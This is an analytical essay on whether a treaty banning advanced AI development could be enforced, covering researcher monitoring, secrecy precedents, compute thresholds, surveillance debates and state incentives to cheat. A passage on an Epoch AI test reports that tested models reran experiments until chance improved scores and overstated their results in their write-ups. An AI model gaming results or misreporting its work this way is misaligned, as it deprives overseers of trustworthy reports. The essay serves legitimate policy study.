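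Governments could know a few hundred people by name, find them good jobs and notice if several of them disappeared at once. But a country planning to cheat could identify the same people and try to recruit them. Two large states could probably also interview 5,000 people regularly.

With 70,000 people, officials would probably have to interview a sample and rely on auditors in universities and companies. For the million hardware workers, Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring companies rather than individuals, because a small rogue group could not build a chip factory. Tens of millions of programmers and students would be too many to interview. Unless the authorities began to monitor private computers and communications, they could rely only on ordinary legal deterrence, the lack of funding and publication opportunities, and the limits on chips.

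No data supports the 99.9% figure, and the people left over would be the most determined. The supplement acknowledges that no law can stop a scientist from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some people in the industry already say openly that humanity should give way to AI. It says police and intelligence services would deal with underground networks as they would with somebody enriching uranium in a garage.

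The danger from the remaining holdouts depends on how much a few people can do without the support of an industry. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would notice a large secret project, but they are less confident about small ones, which might need only a handful of researchers and common hardware. Seventy holdouts might be enough if progress could come from a theoretical insight, but they would hardly matter if it requires repeated experiments on thousands of chips.

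### Born secret

The closest precedent for Article VIII is American nuclear secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about bomb design and the production of bomb fuel secret by default. Under this rule, known as "born secret", even a weapon design that a private citizen works out at home is a government secret.

The government tested the doctrine in court in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The article's author had pieced the explanation together from public sources and conversations. A federal judge blocked publication for several months, but the government dropped the case as moot once similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

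An American court was willing to block a publication about the hydrogen bomb, but the order did not keep the idea secret, because other people could work it out too. Bombs remained rare anyway because, even for someone who understands the principle, building one requires enriched uranium or plutonium. AI researchers would likewise need chips. If they came to need very few, a leaked AI method would be far more dangerous than a leaked bomb diagram.

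The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets US agencies put a secrecy order on a patent application, which bars the inventor from publishing the invention or even using it. Scher and colleagues report that agencies have placed hundreds of these orders on cryptography patents over the decades. The law works because inventors bring their ideas to the government themselves. AI researchers can post papers or code online without asking permission, so a similar rule for AI would have to require them to submit their work before publishing it.

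### Cryptography until the 1990s

For decades the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Until 1996, the State Department's arms-export rules limited private companies' ability to develop and use it. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, describes the attempt to control encryption in the 1990s as ultimately a failure.

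The controls delayed the spread of encryption while few people outside governments wanted it, but they failed once ordinary businesses and internet users needed it and foreigners could write the software themselves. AI already has a mass market, so a government that began restricting AI research today would start from roughly the position in which it lost control of encryption. Advocates of a ban would reply that people defied the encryption rules because they thought encryption made them safer, and that fewer would defy a ban if they believed the forbidden research might kill them.

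Some of the most relevant free-speech law also comes from disputes over encryption. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but said the government may consider what the code does when it runs. A paper that explains an algorithm in English is even closer to ordinary speech. Since the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, courts have applied a heavy presumption against government attempts to block a publication in advance.

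A treaty would not remove this obstacle. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court's lead opinion put the Constitution above international agreements. The US government could more easily cut off public funding or act against companies that train with forbidden methods. Scher and colleagues suggest that domestic efforts start with funding and publication. China's courts place no comparable limit on its government, so the United States might be the partner that struggles to carry out the ban on publishing and teaching.

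### Flu papers and laser enrichment

Biologists faced a similar question in 2011. Two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. After the teams revised their papers, the board changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

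Flu researchers agreed to pause this line of work in the meantime. But by the time the board saw the papers, the experiments were over and many people knew the results. An authority that waits for a finished manuscript has little left to suppress, which helps explain why Article IX so strongly emphasizes knowing what researchers are working on.

Since the 1970s, governments have let physicists openly publish much of the basic science of laser uranium enrichment, which uses finely tuned light to separate the isotope used in bombs. Governments have mostly intervened late in development. In 2001, for example, the US Department of Energy classified details of one such method, although a private company had developed it.

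So far nobody has found a laser method of enriching uranium that is cheap enough to use in a basement, and non-proliferation has survived, but nobody knew this in advance. If someone had found a cheap method, governments could still have tried to control the raw uranium. Some supporters of an AI ban take encouragement from this. They think authorities could ignore most computer science and act only against work that clearly makes training cheaper, because large investors would then stay away. But a great many amateurs would probably like to improve AI, whereas few want to improve nuclear weapons. Social stigma would have to provide some of the restraint that the difficulty of getting uranium provides now.

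### The 2026 pause in cryptography research

The most recent precedent involves AI companies. While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. On 3 December, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-breaking and eavesdropping service, had asked both companies to pause such research.

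In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) traces the affair to private talks that began in the summer. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. Geo News cites two unnamed sources who say that Google also paused, nearly halting its cryptography research in November, and one who says Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The NSA is also considering rules that would require government security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see important findings first. It is unclear whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

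Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) responded in a joint statement on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, but argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating on a podcast the next day, calling encryption a special case in which the government was right to decide who sees what.

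Supporters of a research ban can point out that a request, without any new law, was apparently enough to halt much of the work that worried the NSA. A few companies did that work, and frontier AI research is similarly concentrated, at least for now.

But two companies had found weaknesses independently within months of each other, which suggests that others will too. A source in Geo News said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, while Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects foreign companies to carry on with any work that Americans are forbidden to do, because there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". His objection is strongest against a ban by one country. MIRI's draft would also restrict China, but only if China complied.

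Secrecy is also much easier in this case because it doesn't have to last as long. Newer encryption standards don't share the weaknesses, and the two companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, so the secret has to last only months, at least for those companies. A method for building superintelligence would stay dangerous until somebody learned to build it safely, which might take decades.

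### Can anyone restrict mathematics?

Training a model consists largely of linear algebra, statistics and optimization (finding the values that make some quantity as small or as large as possible). The basic optimization method, gradient descent, dates from 1847. Engineers, economists and climate scientists all use these tools, so no government could ban the subjects. MIRI's draft instead restricts new results according to their effect on AI.

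A result's effect on AI may not be obvious when it appears. Suppose a mathematician finds a much faster way to multiply large matrices, which would speed up weather forecasting, bridge design and AI training. Under Article VIII, the discovery could count as restricted because it greatly reduces the cost of developing general-purpose AI. The mathematician could ask the Research Controls division for a ruling or report an accidental discovery, but only after recognising that the result mattered to AI. Even then, keeping it from AI developers would mean keeping it from everyone else.

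The transformer would have posed the opposite problem. Its inventors presented it in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages and tested it on translation, so a reviewer applying the draft's exemption for particular applications might well have let it through.

Enforcers could restrict large-scale tests of new training methods instead of trying to control the underlying theorems. Many ideas for training AI fail on large models, and testing them at that scale requires chips that inspectors can monitor. A mathematician could publish the faster multiplication method, but the technical body could refuse to add it to the list of methods approved for monitored runs. This would protect science better than a publication ban, but it would leave the knowledge available to anyone with a secret cluster. It also assumes that small experiments are a poor guide to large ones, and AI researchers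 disagree about how far that is true.

### Released models and automated researchers

A research ban would also come too late to suppress much of this knowledge. The transformer paper and thousands of its successors are in libraries and on private disks worldwide. Many people also have capable models on their own disks. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, had 8 million users by April 2025. Anyone who downloads a released model can train it further or use it to understand published methods.

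It might eventually discover new ones. Article IX's interviews and employment records are no use against software, so inspectors would have to monitor how people use models instead. This is hard even in a declared data center, and inspectors would have little chance of monitoring a downloaded model on a private cluster.

AI systems are not yet very good at inventing training methods by themselves, according to a test by Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 a strong existing method and asked each to invent a better one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model learns from its own past mistakes, taken from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

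On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But its technique made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the evaluators compared results after similar amounts of time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both write-ups overstated the results.

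Epoch AI then tried newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a partial reconstruction of the human technique, but it still fell short of the original. Publication evidently helped, though not enough for the models to solve the task. A censor who withdrew the paper now would be too late, because models have already learned its contents.

The experiment was small by the treaty's standards. If the GPUs were comparable to H100s, an undeclared cluster of 16 could supply 3,000 GPU-hours in about eight days, and each of the many short runs would fall below the monitoring threshold. The work would be illegal only under the research ban, and inspectors looking for large clusters would miss it.

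Epoch AI's result concerns a single invention, and other evidence is less reassuring for a censor. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that an automated search, in which language models proposed ideas and a computer tested them, cut the time for a small training task from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. On a second task, from the later stage of training, the search raised the score from 48.0% to 69.4%. However, the ideas tended to stop improving early, and beating a standard baseline is easier than matching the best new human work.

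Models can also help an underground group without inventing anything on their own. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program for retraining a model run faster. Some used Fable 5 and others used Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. The group with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small trial on one engineering task, but if such gains carry over to research in general, ten people in secret with the newer model could do the work of 18 with the older one, and a headcount from 2025 would understate what a small group can achieve.

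## Would a lasting ban end in surveillance of everyone?

Matthew Barnett argues that a lasting ban needs a police state. His argument depends on his prediction that people will eventually be able to train dangerous AI on ordinary computers. Inspectors can watch large data centers, and two determined states could keep track of a few thousand specialists, but neither measure would help much if ordinary computers were enough.

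### Barnett's argument

The reasoning in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* goes roughly like this:

- Hardware and training methods keep improving, so any given level of AI gets cheaper to build each year.
- Nothing stops the price from falling until dangerous training fits on ordinary machines.
- Whoever breaks the ban can expect to become immensely rich, so somebody will always want to.
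- At that point only a global police state could stop everyone who tries.

Barnett imagines an international ban that raises chip prices elevenfold, an increase of 1,000%. The price of computation halves every two to three years, so three and a half halvings would cancel the increase within about a decade. He thinks most progress in methods comes from small experiments and freely shared papers. To stop that, governments would have to police "what is ordinarily considered free speech".

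Barnett uses the human brain to estimate how low the price could go. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate is that a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A 32-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so their brain has done about 10²⁴ operations. Barnett concludes that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. He sees little reason for the price to stop falling there, since evolution did not select brains for being cheap to manufacture in a modern economy.

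By coincidence, that is also the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and 16 H100s could reach it in two years. The brain estimate therefore implies that a small company could train human-level AI, though a laptop would still be far too slow. Hardware progress alone would take 20 to 30 years to cut the cost from $1 million to $1,000. If training methods also improved threefold a year, it would take about five. Barnett's argument therefore depends much more on progress in algorithms than in chips.

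He claims that the ban would eventually fail without a police state, but he calls his conclusion uncertain and doesn't accuse advocates of wanting one.

### A regulator whose job keeps growing

The economist Robin Hanson makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on superintelligence becoming possible on a laptop. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year over four years, with a plausible range from threefold to thirtyfold. Each year, more companies and governments can therefore afford AI of any given power. A regulator who wants to keep the same rules for that level of AI has to regulate all of them, so a treaty between the United States and China soon covers too few.

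Hanson adds that there is no clear line between AI and other software, and that regulators tend to expand their powers even when the technology doesn't change. He sees a real risk that an AI agency would end up overseeing most computer hardware and software. A regulator could avoid some of this by controlling only the most powerful systems at any given time and relaxing the rules on older ones. But a ban would cap how powerful systems can become, so a growing number of developers would reach the cap and need monitoring.

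Hanson's tenfold figure measures the price of answers, not the compute needed for training. The same is true of Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Answers get cheaper partly because companies keep training smaller models that do the work of larger ones, and a ban would prohibit or supervise much of that training. Hanson's trend would probably slow under the regime he is worried about, but it wouldn't stop, because chips and software for running existing models could still improve.

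### How fast does the need for compute fall?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) is the source of the usual figure for training. It compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a little under threefold a year. The plausible range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which gives a yearly factor between 1.8 and 5.

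In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) investigated the source of these gains. The earlier estimate implied a 22,000-fold improvement over the eleven years. The innovations they tested on small models, combined with others from the literature, explained less than a hundredfold. Most of the remainder came from the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. For people who could afford only small runs, progress had been much slower, at most about 1.5-fold a year.

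This is good news for advocates of a ban, since a ban would limit everyone to smaller runs. But an underground group would already have the transformer, so it wouldn't have to start from the methods of 2012.

Suppose that methods improve by a constant factor each year and nobody moves the draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP or its monitoring line at 10²². The number of years until a smaller run can do the work of a larger one is then

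years = log(larger run ÷ smaller run) ÷ log(yearly factor).

For a hundredfold gap and threefold progress per year, that is 2 ÷ 0.477, or 4.2 years. The table shows the result for other rates. Its last column starts from 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of recent frontier training runs.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Years until 10²² FLOP buys what 10²⁴ buys today | Years until 10²² FLOP buys what 10²⁶ buys today |
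|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 4 | 8 |
| 1.7-fold | half that pace | 8 | 17 |
| 1.5-fold | upper estimate for small runs, from Gundlach and colleagues | 11 | 23 |
| 1.2-fold | illustration: a research ban that works fairly well | 25 | 51 |
| 1.1-fold | illustration: a research ban that works very well | 48 | 97 |

If the world stopped adding chips but let researchers carry on, a reasonable guess is that algorithmic progress would continue at half its usual pace, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed in 2026 that about half of algorithmic progress depends on growth in hardware. In a run of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, freezing compute at the start of 2027 roughly halved the later pace of software progress and delayed AI that can automate coding from 2030 to 2039. Freezing it at the start of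 2029 delayed such AI by only about a year, because the chips for the research already existed by then.

A hundredfold improvement would also make the draft's limit of 16 undeclared H100s too high. To ensure that the owner of an undeclared cluster could do no more with it than today, the authorities would have to cut the limit a hundredfold, to about a sixth of one H100, which is roughly a high-end gaming card. After 4 years at the fastest rate in the table, or 48 at the slowest, inspectors who had started with warehouse-sized data centers would need to know about gaming computers.

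That would remove the safety margin that Scher and colleagues built into their thresholds, though it wouldn't mean that gamers could build superintelligence, since nobody thinks today's 10²⁴ FLOP models are superintelligent. The authorities would have to decide whether to restore the margin by extending enforcement to home computers, without knowing exactly how much computing power would be dangerous.

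### Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon"

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" contains the best-known picture of what surveillance of everyone might look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound all day, and AI classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a "patriot monitoring station" reviews the feed and can question the wearer, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other overseers watch the officers.

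Bostrom calculates that governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the monitoring could save money on balance, because it would greatly reduce ordinary crime.

Such a system would work well for catching someone who trained AI at home. The authorities wouldn't need to break encryption, since the tag would capture whatever the wearer typed and what appeared on the screen.

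Bostrom argues that if anybody could cause mass destruction with materials that are already everywhere, a society would need something like the surveillance in the vignette to survive. That argument is conditional, though the vignette is often taken for a proposal. Cherwell's *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, an Oxford student newspaper's report on a talk he gave in 2019, quotes him as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". In the paper he says almost nothing about the downsides, explains that this isn't because he thinks them weak, and gives no verdict on the overall balance. He does mention that better social control could help despots survive rebellions.

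Bostrom also points out that a reliable system of this kind would take many years to build, while the dangerous invention might come with little warning, so putting the question off could be risky. A government that accepted his reasoning might start building the panopticon while training still required a data center, in case training later stopped requiring one, and surveillance could then arrive well before anyone knew it was necessary.

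### Rules for chips instead of people

Scott Alexander thinks warnings of a panopticon are badly exaggerated. He wrote *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* in 2026 to defend Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Plan A would require chip factories, their customers and data centers to register with governments and submit to inspections. Alexander compares this to the American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and pass inspections, but a month's supply still costs $14, and most people who don't make or sell Xanax never notice the rules. He guesses that Plan A would raise the AI chip industry's regulatory burden from about average among American industries to around the 95th percentile.

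He also says that nobody would need a licence for a laptop. An H100 AI chip costs $40,000, and large numbers of small chips are a poor substitute because they have too little memory and communicate too slowly. The largest training run spread over many sites reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that run used AI chips. Plan A estimates that somebody would need 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model, and nobody could use that many in secret.

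Alexander expects consumer hardware to double from its present level around the mid-2030s if current growth rates continue. If it were on course to do so, governments could tax it or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Either measure would affect ordinary buyers without requiring anyone to monitor them.

Alexander's defence works better for a delay until 2040 than for a lasting ban, because his figure of 5% to 10% of the world's devices is based on today's training methods. If methods improved threefold a year, the share needed to train the same model would fall to between 0.05% and 0.1% in about four years, and to one device in every 100,000 or 200,000 in a little over eight. Criminals have hijacked more machines than that to send spam. Plan A would also publish all AI research, so everyone would have the better methods. MIRI's draft is meant to restrict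 them, which gives it a better chance of avoiding the need to monitor home computers but would do more harm to science.

### The argument on LessWrong

In 2026 several people who favour slowing AI down argued about this among themselves. Adam Scholl began by writing that it is probably possible in principle to train superintelligence on a laptop, and that people who call for a halt tend not to mention this. He supports banning AI data centers, and thinks training is currently so inefficient that rules about as light as the IAEA's might delay superintelligence by years or even decades. But he expects somebody to build it eventually unless governments adopt far more invasive measures.

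Habryka disagreed about the timing. He thought it could be more than 100 years before total surveillance was the only way to enforce a ban, because a society that saw this coming could stop making more efficient chips and stop the research that makes training cheaper. In the meantime, engineers could develop computers that protect their owners' privacy but block dangerous programs.

Limiting hardware is the easier part of enforcing a ban. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay about delaying the computer emulation of brains, identifies chip factories as the weak point, because the most advanced ones are few, expensive and easy for a state to shut down. A government that controlled them could stop chips from improving without watching anyone else.

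Habryka proposed requiring signed code on the AI chips that people would still buy, if they cost more than about $1,000. Such a chip checks each program for a cryptographic signature and runs it only if an approved authority has signed it. He pointed out that iPhones, Android phones and game consoles already work in a similar way, and that few of their owners feel oppressed.

Nick Tarleton replied that no law requires phones to work like that, and that people who dislike it can buy a computer that runs anything. He also thought the rule would affect far more people than nuclear inspections do. But he conceded that the important freedoms would survive if unrestricted general-purpose processors stayed on sale and only a few chipmakers had to comply. In that case, he could see calling the scheme no more invasive than nuclear controls.

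Another participant doubted that governments could draw the line there. AI chips are good at multiplying matrices, which is useful for many other things, and in 15 years any serious cluster, such as one for rendering films, might be able to train better models than today's. On this view, machines that hardly count as data centers could be capable of dangerous training within 10 to 15 years. Habryka answered that those clusters could run signed code too. He thought this would be annoying but not very costly outside AI. Someone would still have to examine the programs and decide which ones to sign, and a program that trains an AI can look a lot like one that uses matrices for something else.

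The participants also disagreed about how many people would want to break the rules. Habryka puts much of his hope in stigma, which would keep talent and money out of the field. Scholl thinks stigma works better against engineered pandemics, because only an unusually deluded or malicious person would want to start one, while plenty of ordinary people could persuade themselves that superintelligence would be wonderful. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would destroy a city if it were easy. If Scholl is right, far more would be willing to build superintelligence.

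### Gradual progress or a sudden leap

Habryka accepts that if people could train superintelligence on an ordinary 2026 laptop, governments would have no choice but to take drastic and invasive measures. Barnett agrees, but the two disagree about whether training will inevitably become possible with so little computing power. That depends on whether people without large computers can keep finding big improvements in training methods.

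Tarleton distinguished two ways training might become efficient enough to run on a single PC. People might find such a method only after years of experiments on large clusters, which is what he took Habryka to assume, or they might find it without those experiments, which is what he took Scholl to predict. A ban on large clusters blocks the first route but does little to prevent the second. Tarleton thinks it fairly likely that purely theoretical work could produce a much more efficient approach, though not necessarily one that runs on a laptop.

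The brain is the main evidence that such an approach exists. One participant objected that a brain doesn't learn from scratch, because evolution did much of the work in advance and stored the results in the genome. Someone starting with random numbers on a laptop would have no such help. The participant found it more plausible that people could gather ready-made pieces and complete the system with a few weeks or months of training. Downloaded models might be such pieces, and a ban can't recall them.

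The physicist Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, immensely destructive procedures that are nearly impossible to govern. Nielsen once thought that physics and the state of technology determined whether such recipes exist, but he came to think that accidental facts about the world matter too. For example, a molecule that would start a pandemic in one population might do nothing in another with the right antibodies. This partly supports Habryka, because a ban could change some of these facts, such as how many powerful chips are in private hands. But Nielsen also recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, said the atomic bomb would never go off. Experts in today's AI may be no better at ruling out a method that nobody has thought of yet.

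The transformer is evidence for both sides. Its inventors trained their larger model on eight chips in three and a half days, using about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. That is less than 1/400 of the draft's monitoring threshold, and one H100 could repeat the training in under seven hours. A small group could make a similar discovery under a ban without exceeding any limit on compute. But companies needed far more hardware to find out how well the design worked at large scale, and a secret group might not recognise the importance of what it had found.

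Habryka is about 85% confident that ending industrial-scale investment would be enough, and that independent researchers wouldn't build superintelligence any time soon. He concedes that the remaining risk of a sudden breakthrough might justify giving up substantial civil liberties, though he would take the basic steps first. If he is wrong, governments would have to choose between monitoring everyone's computers and letting the ban lapse. Scholl expects them to face that choice, but still wants the data centers closed now to give researchers more time to learn how to build superintelligence safely.

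## Would states keep to the ban?

Governments that sign a ban can also break it, and they can hide violations better than any underground group. They have their own laboratories, secrecy laws and armies, and nobody polices them. The United States and China matter most, because they have most of the chips and would run the council that enforces the rules.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a state gains V if it builds a superintelligence that works as intended, and loses D if the attempt ends in catastrophe, which has probability p. In this simple model, a state that keeps to the ban gains and loses nothing. The expected gain from cheating is then

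(1 − p)V − pD,

which is positive when p is below V ÷ (V + D). The values below are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as success is good (D = 9V), cheating has a positive expected value when p, the risk of catastrophe, is below 10%. A leader who puts the risk at 20% has no reason to cheat, even if nobody is watching. A leader who puts it at 5% expects to gain 0.95V − 0.45V, or half of V, by cheating.

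Only a penalty would deter the leader who believes the risk is 5%. Suppose the penalty equals V, and other states detect the project with probability q and stop it if they do. The expected gain is then (1 − q) × 0.5V − qV, which is negative when q is above one third. If the state suffers the penalty but still finishes the project, q has to exceed one half. Enforcers can therefore deter this leader with a lower chance of detection if they can stop the projects they find.

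Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and they think that should be enough to motivate governments. In this example, a leader would be indifferent at exactly 10%. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Under the formula above, Compton's limit implies that a catastrophe is more than 300,000 times as bad as success is good.

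### What leaders believe about the danger

A state also has to consider what its rival will do. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can each race or pause. Racing makes a state faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hits both. For two equally capable states in a contest where the winner takes everything, their formulas give these results in one of their main cases:

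- If catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race whatever the other does.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races.
- Above 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races.

If leaders came to believe that anyone who builds superintelligence dies, keeping the ban would be in each state's own interest, and they would mainly worry about whether the other side had understood the danger. If they believe the winner takes all and the danger is modest, they are in a race, and reassurance won't end it. Between these extremes, neither government wants to cheat, but each needs assurance that the other won't. Inspections may be enough to sustain the ban in that case, because they show each side whether the other is complying.

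The thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser still gets 30% of the value of winning. In the model, a state that is well ahead can also pause while the weaker state races to overtake it.

These results are too favourable to a permanent ban, because the model assumes that a state that pauses can still win, and win safely. Two equal states that both pause each have a half chance of the prize. That fits a pause that ends in safe superintelligence, but under a permanent ban no state ever gets the prize. In the simple V and D model, a 15% risk deters a state that is sure it can finish the project only if catastrophe is more than 5.7 times as bad as success is good, compared with 1.6 times in the model used for these results.

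Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, argue that leaders increasingly fear losing control. They point to the open letters and opinion polls since 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then founded. Officials seem to take the danger more seriously than before, but signing a declaration is much easier than giving up a technological lead.

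### What happens in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how rival AI teams can push each other into risks that none of them wants. In its model, each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The chance that the winning AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. A team's enmity is the share of the prize's value it loses if another team wins safely, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

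The table applies their formulas to the case where capability varies as much between teams as safety can.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everybody knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility both raise the risk. So does information about rivals, because a leading team that knows another is close behind will cut corners to stay ahead. While a ban holds, inspections reassure each side that the other hasn't started. But if the ban collapsed, both governments would begin the race knowing a great deal about each other's chips and researchers, which in this model is usually more dangerous than knowing little.

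In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett compares AI to tax havens. Governments have a strong common interest in a minimum tax on capital, but any country that undercuts the others attracts their money, and repeated international efforts haven't stopped the undercutting. The rewards from AI could be far greater. Barnett thinks a country that broke the ban might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

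The comparison with tax havens works if leaders expect AI to be like a very good investment. A tax haven gains while other countries bear the losses, but a country that lost control of a superintelligence would be among its victims. Tax havens also don't face the threat of military attack, as a country that broke the ban might. Still, they show that a common interest is not enough to keep states to an agreement when cheating is profitable and the penalties are weak.

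### How quickly other countries catch up

A ban that left out a capable country would soon fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Outsiders can also misjudge how advanced a country's AI is. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent considerably less than American companies were spending on their best models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). If American intelligence missed a project that its developers were about to publish, it could also miss one they wanted to hide.

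Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that restrictions tend to shift AI capability without stopping it. Within a year of the United States tightening its chip controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, which the controls were meant to prevent. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. The company had to switch them off for everyone, and pointed out that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that worried officials. Both cases involved one government acting alone, so they are weak evidence about a ban that China had also agreed to.

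American companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI said in early 2025 it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Developers everywhere distil their own models, so the dispute is about permission and how much of China's progress the copying explains.

How much a country depends on copying matters for a ban, because a country that depends on it slows down when there is nothing new to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. Catching up takes longer than the original lead because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. Gan fits a model to these assumptions and finds that diffusion from the leader supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.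 Nobody has measured this share, and the result is sensitive to the assumed lead. A simpler version of the calculation gives 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month one.

If diffusion matters that much, halting the leading companies would slow everyone else too. But MIRI's draft lets companies keep running their existing models. A country that was behind could keep distilling those models in secret until it caught up with them, and it would have to rely on its own research only after that.

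### How much time there is to respond

Gan also asks whether two rivals would keep to a pause if each could advance in secret. In his example, full cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If a breakout is detected in time, the open race resumes. A detection chance of about 32% therefore makes cheating unprofitable. These payoffs are illustrative too, so it is a coincidence that the result is close to the one third above.

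That level of monitoring could deter a government from cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that chance to 5% would take about 4.5 times as much monitoring as either country in his example would agree to pay for. Countries that feared extinction would presumably pay more.

The time available to respond also shrinks during a pause. Gan assumes that the world's computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that cheated could catch up with the paused leader in 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors therefore have to find violations ever sooner, which costs more. In the example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

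Taken at face value, Gan's result means that an indefinite ban would fail within three years, because computing power keeps growing. MIRI's draft should slow that growth by banning research into better chips. The slower the growth, the more time inspectors would have, although better training methods could take away some of that time. Gan's result is a stronger warning about pauses that do nothing to slow the growth.

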